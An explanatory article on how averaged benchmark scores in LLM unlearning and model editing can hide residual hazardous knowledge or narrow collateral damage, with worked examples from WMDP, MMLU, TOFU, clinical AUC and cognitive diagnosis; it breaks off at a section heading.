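# How average scores hide narrow capability changes in unlearning and model editing

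## What removal and editing do to a model, and how the result is scored

Machine unlearning and model editing are techniques for changing an AI model's knowledge after training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or Harry Potter is stored somewhere in those weights, but not in a labelled place, so nobody can remove it by opening a file and deleting a line.

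There are good reasons to remove information from a trained model. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors have sued over copyrighted books, and some developers fear that a model with expert knowledge of viruses or software exploits could help somebody build a weapon. The straightforward solution is to take the offending documents out of the training data and retrain from scratch. Doing this for every request costs far too much with a large model, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

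Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or skill, such as a private person's biography or a branch of virology. Model editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about only one chosen fact, such as who runs a company. Withheld training prevents the capability from forming during training. In its simplest version, the developer filters out hazardous documents before training starts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that most users of a model have no say in this filtering, and that anyone able to fine-tune the finished model (train it further on new examples) may put the missing material back.

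Withholding data from training also makes the result harder to score. Unlearning and editing both start from an original model, which a tester can compare with the changed one. A model that never saw the data has no such original, so the proper comparison is an otherwise identical model trained on everything, which requires a second training run.

### Unlearning

The usual recipe needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set holds data on which behaviour should stay the same. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general objective as

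$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The forgetting loss $\ell_f$ is high while the model still has the targeted material, the retaining loss $\ell_r$ is high when the model has drifted on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets how much that drift counts. At $\lambda = 0$, nothing protects the rest of the model. The two losses conflict because a page about a dangerous virus is mostly ordinary English. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) makes this point about individual tokens. Penalizing the model for predicting a name or a date removes information, but doing the same for "the" or a comma only damages its English.

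Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest choice for $\ell_f$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, in small steps, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent instead raises this loss on the forget set, and the loss has no upper limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed a toy classifier and found that the gradient stays about the same size even for examples the model has already forgotten. The weights therefore keep changing until the model writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding a retaining loss gives a variant named gradient difference, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

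Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It treats each item in the forget set as an example of a bad answer, with no good answer beside it, and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a constant that the experimenter picks. The added 1 stops the loss from falling below zero. Differentiate the expression and out comes the gradient ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and fades towards 0 as the old answer becomes unlikely, so the method eases off on material that has already gone. It eases off slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the probability of an answer has to fall ten-billion-fold before the factor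 drops to about 0.18. This sounds absurd until one remembers that an answer's probability is a product over its tokens: for a twenty-token answer, each token need only become about three times less likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, defines its losses on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text, rather than on its output probabilities. The experimenter picks one layer and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed. On hazardous text, the forgetting loss is the squared distance between that layer's activations and $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$, where the constant $c$ makes the target vector long. On harmless text, the retaining loss is the squared distance between the layer's activations and those of the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights of only three layers, and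 the later layers receive noise when the text is hazardous.

The result depends heavily on which harmless text is used to preserve the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues collected retain sets of biology and computer-science text, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set retaught the model the hazardous material. The retaining loss therefore protects performance on general prose but does little for harmless science closely related to the forget set.

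### Editing single facts

Model-editing methods describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the running example of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the subject is Michael Jordan, the relation is the sport he plays, and the edit changes the object from basketball to baseball. The paper's method, MEMIT, belongs to the locate-and-edit family. It treats the model's feed-forward layers (MLPs) as lookup tables that take in a vector encoding the subject (the key) and return a vector encoding what the model associates with that subject (the value).

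Locating comes first. Meng and colleagues disabled parts of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and measured which parts mattered for recalling facts; the answer was the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. To make the edit, MEMIT searches for a hidden vector which, placed at the last token of "Michael Jordan", makes the model answer "baseball" after a variety of opening words. It then works out the weight changes that will produce this vector, spreading the job over the six layers. Within each layer the change has an exact formula:

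$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, and $R$ is the gap between the values wanted and the values the present weights give. $C_0$ stands for the old keys, and the larger it is, the less the formula disturbs them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between preservation and memorisation, which is about right. Because nobody has a list of the facts a model holds, Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ as a scaled average over the keys that a sample of text produces. The formula therefore strongly protects associations that appear often in the sample but gives rare ones very little protection.

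AlphaEdit, a later method, changes the same MLP weights but projects the change onto the null space of the old keys, so that multiplying the change by any of those keys gives zero. In principle, the old facts then come out exactly as before, but the old keys are again only a sample. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies this projection to commonsense facts in small models.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction beside it, so the layer uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The developer supplies examples of the desired behaviour and runs ordinary gradient descent. LoRA does not search for where a fact is stored, and it has no built-in term for preserving other facts, so only the training examples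 can protect them. The correction is small in its number of trainable values, but it can still change behaviour a great deal. LoRA can be used for removal as well as editing, and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses it for removal.

### The usual scorecard

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues assembled its 3,668 four-option questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over \$200,000. The questions cover only precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. A model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. The model never has to write out an answer, and Fan and colleagues object that this gives a narrow view of what it would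 write if asked.

A model with no relevant knowledge will score about 25% on such a test, because over many questions it will guess the right option of four about a quarter of the time. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$. Zephyr-7B, an open model that Li and colleagues used, scored 63.7% on the biology questions before any unlearning. By this formula, it knew about 52% of the answers, though the estimate is rough because a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the others. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because consistently avoiding the right answer takes some knowledge of which one it is.

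*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), tests forgetting in a controlled setting. It uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the experimenter can also produce the ideal result, a reference model that never trained on the authors to be forgotten. "Forget quality" comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference model differ in how strongly they favour true answers over false ones. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference.

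The other TOFU score, "model utility", combines three measures on each of three question sets: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these nine numbers so that a single low one clearly lowers the score. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. But each of the nine numbers is itself an average over questions, so it can still hide low scores on a few of them.

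*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its criteria are based on what the parties to a removal request would want. The data owner wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. Unlearning can fail on the last point by making the model abnormally bad at predicting a passage, which is a clue that the passage was in the training data. The company running the model wants the model's other abilities to stay intact, even after a large request or many requests in a row. For the books, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same series, which is much closer in subject to the removed text than Wikitext is to virology papers.

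Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), with 14,079 four-option test questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and at least 100 questions in each. They considered this breadth ideal for finding a model's blind spots, but papers on unlearning mostly report the overall average, which loses that advantage. MT-Bench tests conversation by having a strong language model grade a model's replies over several turns. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), such graders agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other.

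Edits have their own measures. Edit success is the share of edited facts for which the model now gives the new answer. The paraphrase score repeats the check with the question reworded ("What sport does Jordan play professionally?"). Locality, which Meng and colleagues call specificity, is the share of answers that stayed the same among those the edit should not have changed. After an edit to Jordan's sport, for example, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. On zsRE, a common set of factual questions, Meng and colleagues measured locality with a randomly chosen unrelated fact, which is easier to pass than a question about another basketball player. Many papers then combine the measures into one score by taking their harmonic mean.

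All these tests date from before 2025, and most are still in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed, and a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, lists TOFU, WMDP and MUSE among the main benchmarks in current evaluation. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still compared its new method with RMU on WMDP and average MMLU accuracy. Yüce and colleagues list gradient ascent and NPO among the standard methods. For editing, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, ran MEMIT and AlphaEdit as baselines and used zsRE and MMLU. There is less evidence that MT-Bench is still in use, though Fan and colleagues described it in 2025 as part of the routine WMDP evaluation.

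The models are also old, or at least small. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, and the models in *SCAN* have between two billion and eight billion weights. Applying the findings to the largest commercial systems therefore involves some guesswork.

### Two ways to fail

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) sets two goals for unlearning, removal and retention, and a method can meet either one while failing the other.

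Residual capability is knowledge or skill that was targeted for removal but remains in the model afterward. Suppose a shop deletes a former customer's address from its chat assistant. When asked for the address, the assistant replies "I don't know", but when asked to draft a delivery label for the same person, it includes the street and house number.

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or skill that the developer meant to keep. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. A nurse then asks the model why the flu vaccine changes every year, and the model answers incorrectly. The question is harmless, but it draws on adjacent knowledge, which is knowledge close in subject and wording to the deleted material.

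Either error is easy to avoid by committing the other. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question shows no residual capability in its answers, but it is useless. Leaving the model unchanged avoids collateral damage but also leaves all of its hazardous knowledge in place. A forgetting score therefore means little without a retention score, and papers normally report both. Each is typically an average, such as accuracy over all the WMDP biology questions for forgetting and accuracy over all 57 MMLU subjects for retention.

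## How an average conceals a narrow change

An average test score is a weighted sum of the scores on its parts. Sort the questions into subgroups, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, and let $s_g$ be the model's score on subgroup $g$ and $w_g$ the weight of that subgroup. The aggregate score is then

$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

If every question counts the same, $w_g$ is simply the subgroup's share of the questions. Now give the same questions to the changed model, call its scores $s'_g$, and subtract the old total from the new one. The weights are identical in both sums, so

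$$\Delta S = \sum_g w_g s'_g - \sum_g w_g s_g = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta s_g$$

This only works if both models answer the same questions. Otherwise the weights change too, which adds a second term, $\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,s'_g$, to the difference. This term can change the total even when the model hasn't changed. This mistake occurs in practice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared published results for models before and after compression, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In some of the leaderboard pairs, the two runs had no questions in common.

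An average can hide a large change in the model's behaviour on subgroup $g$ in four ways. The subgroup may have a small weight (dilution), or gains elsewhere may offset its loss (cancellation). Its weight may be zero because no question tests it (absence). Or the metric may give a $\Delta s_g$ near zero despite the change (insensitivity).

### Dilution

Take virology in MMLU. The version in common use has 14,042 test questions, slightly fewer than the original paper counts, and 166 of them are about virology. That is a weight of 1.18%. Suppose an unlearning method pushes virology accuracy from 55% down to 25%, which is what guessing would give. The model has lost about 50 correct answers, and the overall score moves by

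$$\frac{166}{14{,}042} \times (-30) \approx -0.35 \text{ points}$$

Some papers instead average the 57 subject scores, which gives each subject equal weight regardless of its size. The fall is then 0.53 points. Neither fall would worry anyone reading a results table, and the earlier, smaller one is below the standard error of an MMLU score near 65%, about 0.4 points.

By the same formula, MMLU would drop by only 0.65 points if virology accuracy fell from 55% to zero. A developer who accepts any model that loses less than one point on MMLU would therefore never reject a model for a drop in virology alone.

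MMLU's subject scores are also averages, so they can hide narrow changes too. Suppose 20 of the 166 virology questions concern vaccines, and the model goes from answering 12 of those correctly to 6. The virology score falls by 3.6 points and the overall MMLU score by 0.04.

The subgroups hidden by an average can also be ranges of predicted risk. Clinical risk models are often judged on calibration, meaning how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which patients fall ill. The usual measure sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the error over the bins, weighted by size. If 2% of patients are in a bin where the model predicts a 10% risk and 40% of them fall ill, that bin adds only 0.6 percentage points to the average error. For this reason, *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a way of auditing such models, reports the worst bin for each patient group as well as the average.

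### Cancellation

If the changed model loses those 50 virology answers but gains 50 across the other 56 subjects, less than one per subject, its MMLU score stays the same. Gains that small need no explanation, because any change to the weights will switch the model to the correct answer on some questions where its top choices were nearly tied.

Gains and losses on individual questions can also cancel out. Let $a$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong and $b$ the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is $b - a$, while the share of questions whose result changed is $a + b$. Two models can have the same accuracy whether $a + b$ is 2% or 30%.

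In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changed results "flips" and measured them in compressed models. Across seven tasks and six ways of compressing the weights, accuracy stayed within two points of the original model's, but the flip rate reached 13.6%. Only a mild 8-bit scheme left nearly all the answers unchanged.

It is surprising that flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance, since a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of their wrong answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the probability gap between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers. Under one 4-bit quantization scheme, 13.2% of wrong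 answers changed, compared with 5.0% of right ones.

This mostly balances the gains and losses, but not completely. At those two rates, a model that starts at 65% loses about 3.3 points from right answers that change, and wrong answers worth 4.6 points change too. If a third of those become right, the model regains 1.5 points. Dutta and colleagues note that the true share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. If half become right, the model regains 2.3 points and the net loss is about one point, the kind of figure a paper would call negligible.

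Singh has since repeated this count on a far larger scale, with 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, and the median share of flipped results was 12%. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet in half of those at least 7.2% of the results had flipped. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions on one MMLU subject, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and exactly 17.17% changed from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely by chance in sets this small. The older, cruder compressed models also flipped nearly three times as many results as the recent ones, but the ratio of flips to net change was about five in both groups, so better compression reduced both together.

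Singh also compared two compression methods on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.12% of results went from right to wrong between one method and the other, and 8.54% went from wrong to right. In five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different random sample of text for the compression step changed which method scored higher.

All this evidence comes from compression, which doesn't target any subject. Many of the flips occur on near-ties that could have gone either way, so a 12% flip rate doesn't mean that the model has lost 12% of its knowledge or skills. Unlearning and editing do have targets, so testers have to count right-to-wrong flips by subgroup. Sixty such flips scattered over a thousand questions may be noise, but if 40 of the 60 come from one topic with 50 questions, the model has lost that topic, even though the overall flip rate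 is the same.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same weakness. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual tokens. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one probability rises to 0.8 and the other falls to 0.3125, the perplexity is still 2. Dutta and colleagues point out that adding symmetric noise of any size to the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged while the model's writing gets worse.

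### Absence

MMLU is in English. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon uses an edited model in Portuguese, and its accuracy on medical questions there has dropped from 80% to 50%. Portuguese questions have zero weight in the MMLU score, so the drop contributes $0 \times (-30) = 0$. A bigger test or a closer look could find a loss that was only diluted in the average, but rerunning MMLU would not reveal this one because none of its questions measure it.

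A benchmark can include a subject without testing the topic that matters. If none of the 166 virology questions is about how to store a vaccine, the virology score doesn't measure knowledge of vaccine storage, even when that score is reported separately from the average.

A test set can likewise include patients who have no effect on the metric. A classifier's sensitivity, or true positive rate, is the share of sick people it catches, so only sick people enter the calculation. If a test set includes 400 patients from a minority group and none of them has the disease, the group looks well represented, but the test can't show whether the model misses sick people in that group. *KAISEN* applies this to comparisons of true positive rates between two groups, where the number of positive cases in the smaller group matters and that group's total size does not.

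### Insensitivity

A test can include a question about the changed capability and still miss the change, because multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 before an edit and 0.30 afterwards, with the other three options at 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23. The model scores 1 on that question both times, although it has gone from near certainty to something close to a guess. It may well answer wrongly if the question is worded slightly differently.

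Accuracy also treats all wrong answers as equal. If a model used to overstate a drug dose by a factor of two and now overstates it by a factor of ten, its score stays the same. In the compression experiments, Dutta and colleagues did not count changes from one wrong answer to another as changed answers, partly because users may care less about them. Including them would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%.

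The software that extracts a model's answers can also hide a narrow change. In a small exploratory test on one model, Singh scored the same written solutions to mathematics problems with two different filters for picking out the final number. Accuracy was 23.2% with the stricter filter and 56.6% with the other, because the stricter filter marked correct answers wrong on about a third of all the problems. An edit could have made the model fail every one of those problems without changing the 23.2% score.

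### Averaging retention over several benchmarks

Unlearning papers often go one step further and average the benchmarks themselves. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, give the calculation in full. Their method, LOCUS, looks for the parts of a network that matter most for a hazardous capability and changes only a small share of the weights there, in directions chosen to spare general ability. To measure what survives, they divide the score on each benchmark $b$ after unlearning by the score before, and take the plain mean:

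$$R_b = \frac{U_b(W')}{U_b(W_0)}, \qquad R_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} R_b$$

$W_0$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of five benchmarks. For perplexity, where lower is better, they turn the ratio upside down. The results for one model, Qwen3-8B, look like this, with the ratios recomputed from the scores:

| Benchmark | Original | After gradient ascent | Retained | After LOCUS | Retained |
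|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 56.8 | 84.3% | 64.9 | 96.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.2 | 49.1 | 82.9% | 56.6 | 95.6% |
| HellaSwag | 79.8 | 68.4 | 85.7% | 76.8 | 96.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.1 | 46.2 | 85.4% | 52.1 | 96.3% |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 8.42 | 14.85 | 56.7% | 8.91 | 94.5% |
| Mean by the formula | | | 79.0% | | 95.8% |
| Mean as published | | | 87.4% | | 95.8% |

The published mean for gradient ascent can't be right, since it is higher than all five scores it is supposed to average. The figure for LOCUS does follow from the formula. Whatever its cause, the error makes gradient ascent look better than it was, so it doesn't undermine the paper's main comparison with LOCUS. The separate scores are worth publishing because readers couldn't have noticed the error without them.

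Even the correct mean of 79% describes the effect of gradient ascent poorly. Four benchmarks lost about 15% of their score and the fifth lost over 40%, so none retained close to 79%.

In the virology example, the fall of 0.35 points on MMLU is about 0.5% of Qwen3-8B's starting score of 67.4. MMLU is one of five benchmarks, so aggregate retention falls by only 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the 0.8 points by which the published figure for LOCUS varies from one random seed to another. Das and Roy acknowledge that the aggregate can obscure local failures, so they report the benchmarks individually, but each benchmark score is still an average.

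Dividing by the original score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the model originally scored lower. A point lost on TruthfulQA therefore lowers the average almost one and a half times as much as a point lost on HellaSwag. If the model improves on a benchmark, that ratio goes above 100% and offsets a loss on another. The ratio also doesn't correct for guessing. A model that had forgotten everything MMLU tests would still score about 25%, which counts as 37% retention. Gradient ascent retained 84.3% on MMLU by this formula, but 75% when measured from the guessing level.

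### Why an overall AUC can hide a gap between groups

AUC, the standard score for clinical classifiers, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case (such as a sick patient) a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is an average over pairs of people. Because the two people in a pair may come from different groups, AUC is not a weighted mean of its parts, unlike every aggregate so far except perplexity.

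Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write this out. Let $P_i$ be the number of positives in group $i$ and $N_j$ the number of negatives in group $j$, with $P$ and $N$ the totals. Sorting all the pairs by group gives

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{P_i N_j}{P N}\,\text{AUC}_{ij}$$

where $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ is the chance that a positive from group $i$ outranks a negative from group $j$. The ordinary subgroup AUCs are the terms with $i = j$. All the others compare people across groups, and Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, had already named that quantity the xAUC. The cross-group terms can easily outweigh the rest. With ten groups of equal size and equal disease rates, they make up 90% of the total.

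In Sudjianto and Liu's toy example, group 1 has two positives, scored 0.9 and 0.8, and one negative, scored 0.4. Group 2 has one positive, scored 0.6, and two negatives, scored 0.7 and 0.3. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the overall AUC is 0.889. The one misordered pair is among only two within group 2, so the AUC for that group is 0.5, no better than chance.

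Unlike a weighted mean, an overall AUC can even fall outside the range of the subgroup AUCs. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a map with two regions, one more densely dotted than the other, and uses the horizontal coordinate to predict where the dots are. The AUC is close to chance within each region (0.48 and 0.51), but 0.67 over the whole map, because the coordinate indicates which region a place is in. Similarly, a hospital model could get a respectable overall AUC by learning only that intensive-care patients die more often than outpatients, but it would be no use to a doctor assessing patients within either group.

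Subgroup scores can also hide a problem that appears in the overall score. Suppose the sick patient in group A scores 0.6 and the healthy one 0.4, while in group B the scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Both subgroup AUCs are 1 because the sick patient ranks above the healthy one in each group. The overall AUC is 0.75 because the sick patient in group B ranks below the healthy one in group A. If the hospital treats everyone who scores above 0.5, it treats the sick patient in A and misses the one in B. A table of subgroup AUCs, which usually helps when an overall score is misleading, would not show this problem.

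Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, found a milder version in real records. They tested PREVENT, an equation that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on 166,088 people in the United States. The subgroup AUC was 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for non-Hispanic patients, which looks like equal treatment. When they instead counted every pair that included at least one member of the group, the figures were 0.710 and 0.785.

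That is good evidence that subgroup AUCs can hide a gap, but weaker evidence about which group PREVENT serves worse. When Wang, Hong and colleagues scored the same predictions by whether the patients who fell ill sooner had the higher predicted risk, the gap reversed, with 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for the others. Their summary number can also hide a problem. Among publicly insured patients, the subgroup AUC was only 0.676, but counting the cross-group pairs raised the figure to 0.825. Anyone who reports one of these numbers should also report the other.

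Only an overall AUC of 1 rules all this out. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which gives the two-group case of the formula, notes that every term must then also be 1. When the AUC is lower, a developer who wants a total that can be traced to its parts could also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The Brier score and log loss are both weighted means over patients, so the arithmetic from the virology example applies to them.

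### When the average is the right number

None of this makes averages useless. Let $u_g$ be the share of real use that falls in subgroup $g$, and $c_g$ the cost of one error there. The expected cost of errors in use is

$$\sum_g u_g\, c_g\,(1 - s_g)$$

If an error is equally harmful wherever it occurs and the test has the same mix of questions as real use ($w_g = u_g$), this is a constant times $1 - S$. The average is then enough to choose between two models. A company that sorts customer emails into folders is in roughly this position. One misfiled email is about as annoying as another, and last month's emails are a fair test of next month's. If a new model does worse on refund requests and better on delivery questions, the company can rightly add the two changes together. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough to judge a compressed model when the benchmark closely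 matches the job.

When hazardous knowledge is removed from a model, the errors usually don't matter equally, and the benchmark's mix of questions usually doesn't match the user's. One surviving answer about how to make a virus spread more easily could matter more than a thousand forgotten facts about viral taxonomy. Virology is 1.2% of MMLU, but it might be 40% of what a public health laboratory asks. For that laboratory, a fall in virology accuracy from 55% to 25% would lower overall accuracy by 12 points, while the published MMLU average would fall by about a third of a point.

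## Knowledge that survives behind a low forgetting score

When a developer deliberately removes knowledge from a model, the main concern is any subgroup where the model still scores well. Suppose a test of hacking knowledge covers 13 topics equally. If accuracy drops from 62% to the guessing level of 25% on twelve topics and stays at 62% on the last, the average is 27.8%. The model still answers questions on that last topic as accurately as before, although the average makes the removal look almost complete.

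### One accuracy figure split into thirteen

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of surviving knowledge with cognitive diagnosis, a method from education research. A teacher can't tell from a mark of 60% in arithmetic whether a pupil struggles with fractions or long division, so cognitive diagnosis uses the particular questions the pupil got wrong to infer which skills are weak. UNCD, their version for unlearning, applies this method to language models.

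They first divided the ability they wanted to remove, helping with cyberattacks, into 13 domains from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems. The domains include reconnaissance (learning about a target) and collection (gathering the data to steal). GPT-4o then wrote about 26,000 easy questions, each on a single technique, and 8,000 harder ones that describe a scenario and involve 2.1 techniques on average. Seven doctoral students checked the questions. A table of zeros and ones, called the Q-matrix, records which domains each question tests.

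Cognitive diagnosis needs answers from many pupils. Lang and colleagues ran eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, saved copies of the model at four points during each run, and treated every copy as a separate pupil. They then fitted a model that predicts whether pupil $i$ will answer question $j$ correctly:

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(f\!\left((\theta_i - \beta_j)\odot Q_j\right)\right)$$

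Here $\theta_i$ holds the pupil's mastery of each domain, $\beta_j$ holds the question's difficulty in each domain, and $Q_j$ is the question's row of the Q-matrix. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so domains that the question does not test have no effect. The function $f$ increases with mastery, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Fitting adjusts $\theta$ and $\beta$ until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible, and the fitted $\theta_i$ estimates the pupil's mastery of each domain. If a model answers the easy reconnaissance questions but fails the scenarios that combine reconnaissance with collection, the fit will attribute the weakness mostly to collection.

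On Llama-3-8B, gradient difference cut overall accuracy from 62.0% to 16.8%, below the level of guessing. The diagnosis still showed proficiency in collection, while command and control (communicating with hijacked machines) had fallen much further than other domains. NPO with a retaining loss lowered accuracy to 50.1% and left reconnaissance largely unaffected. With a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on the retain set, gradient ascent ended at 56.3% and NPO at 57.4%. These overall scores are close, but gradient ascent had mainly removed knowledge of resource development (acquiring the accounts and servers for an attack), while NPO had removed some knowledge from several domains.

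This is decent evidence that an average can hide leftover knowledge, but it's less clear whether the fitted model is needed to find it. Averaged over the domains, mastery correlates with plain accuracy at 0.93. With roughly 2,000 easy questions per domain, counting the right answers in each would probably show most of the pattern. The fitted model should help more with the scenario questions, where a wrong answer could come from either of two techniques.

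The scores also depend on the diagnostic model used. For NPO with a retaining loss, overall mastery fell from 57.3 to 48.0 under one diagnostic model and from 69.8 to 67.2 under another. Neither score is the percentage of hazardous knowledge left.

A developer can use such a breakdown to target further unlearning. Lang and colleagues chose four unlearned Llama models that had kept their knowledge of privilege escalation (gaining higher access rights on a machine). They used GPT-4o to write extra forget data on that topic and ran unlearning again. The models became less proficient in that domain and lost a little general ability.

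### Text that follows from the forget set

UNCD can only split knowledge into topics that someone has listed. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether forgetting extends to material that draws on the forget set but is worded very differently. For example, a publisher that has a novel removed from a model might expect the model to get worse at fan fiction about the same characters.

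In a first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then unlearned one novel with NPO. They measured forgetting with membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. Their test, Min-K%, uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a sentence, because a model trained on that sentence usually gives even those tokens a fairly high probability. Fan-fiction sentences scored as less forgotten the further they were from the novel in the model's internal representation.

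Most forget sets have no fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues generate a substitute. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set and use the original to continue sentences from that set. They then rephrase each continuation over several rounds, moving it away from the forget set in the model's representation while favouring words to which the fine-tuned copy assigns high probability. They keep a sentence only if it is fluent, is far enough from the forget set, and gained more probability from the fine-tuning than a quarter of the forget set's own sentences did. They need only a hundred such sentences. They don't use the unlearned model in this process, so the sentences aren't selected for being badly forgotten.

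Jia and colleagues used seven metrics to score 18 unlearned models, which covered every combination of three base models, three forget sets and two methods (NPO and RMU). In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average score on the new sentences differed from that on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of these comparisons and more forgotten in the other nine.

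The result depends heavily on what the model had to forget. The new sentences looked less forgotten in 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel, but in only 15 of 42 each for toxic comments and hazardous biology. Part of the gap for the novel may also come from the fact that a language model wrote the new sentences. Models tend to predict such text easily whether or not they were trained on the subject, so a model never trained on the novel might show part of the same gap. The new sentences do mostly stay on topic. When Jia and colleagues clustered the forget set by topic together with the much larger retain set, 90% of the new sentences fell into clusters dominated by the forget set.

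### Indirect questions

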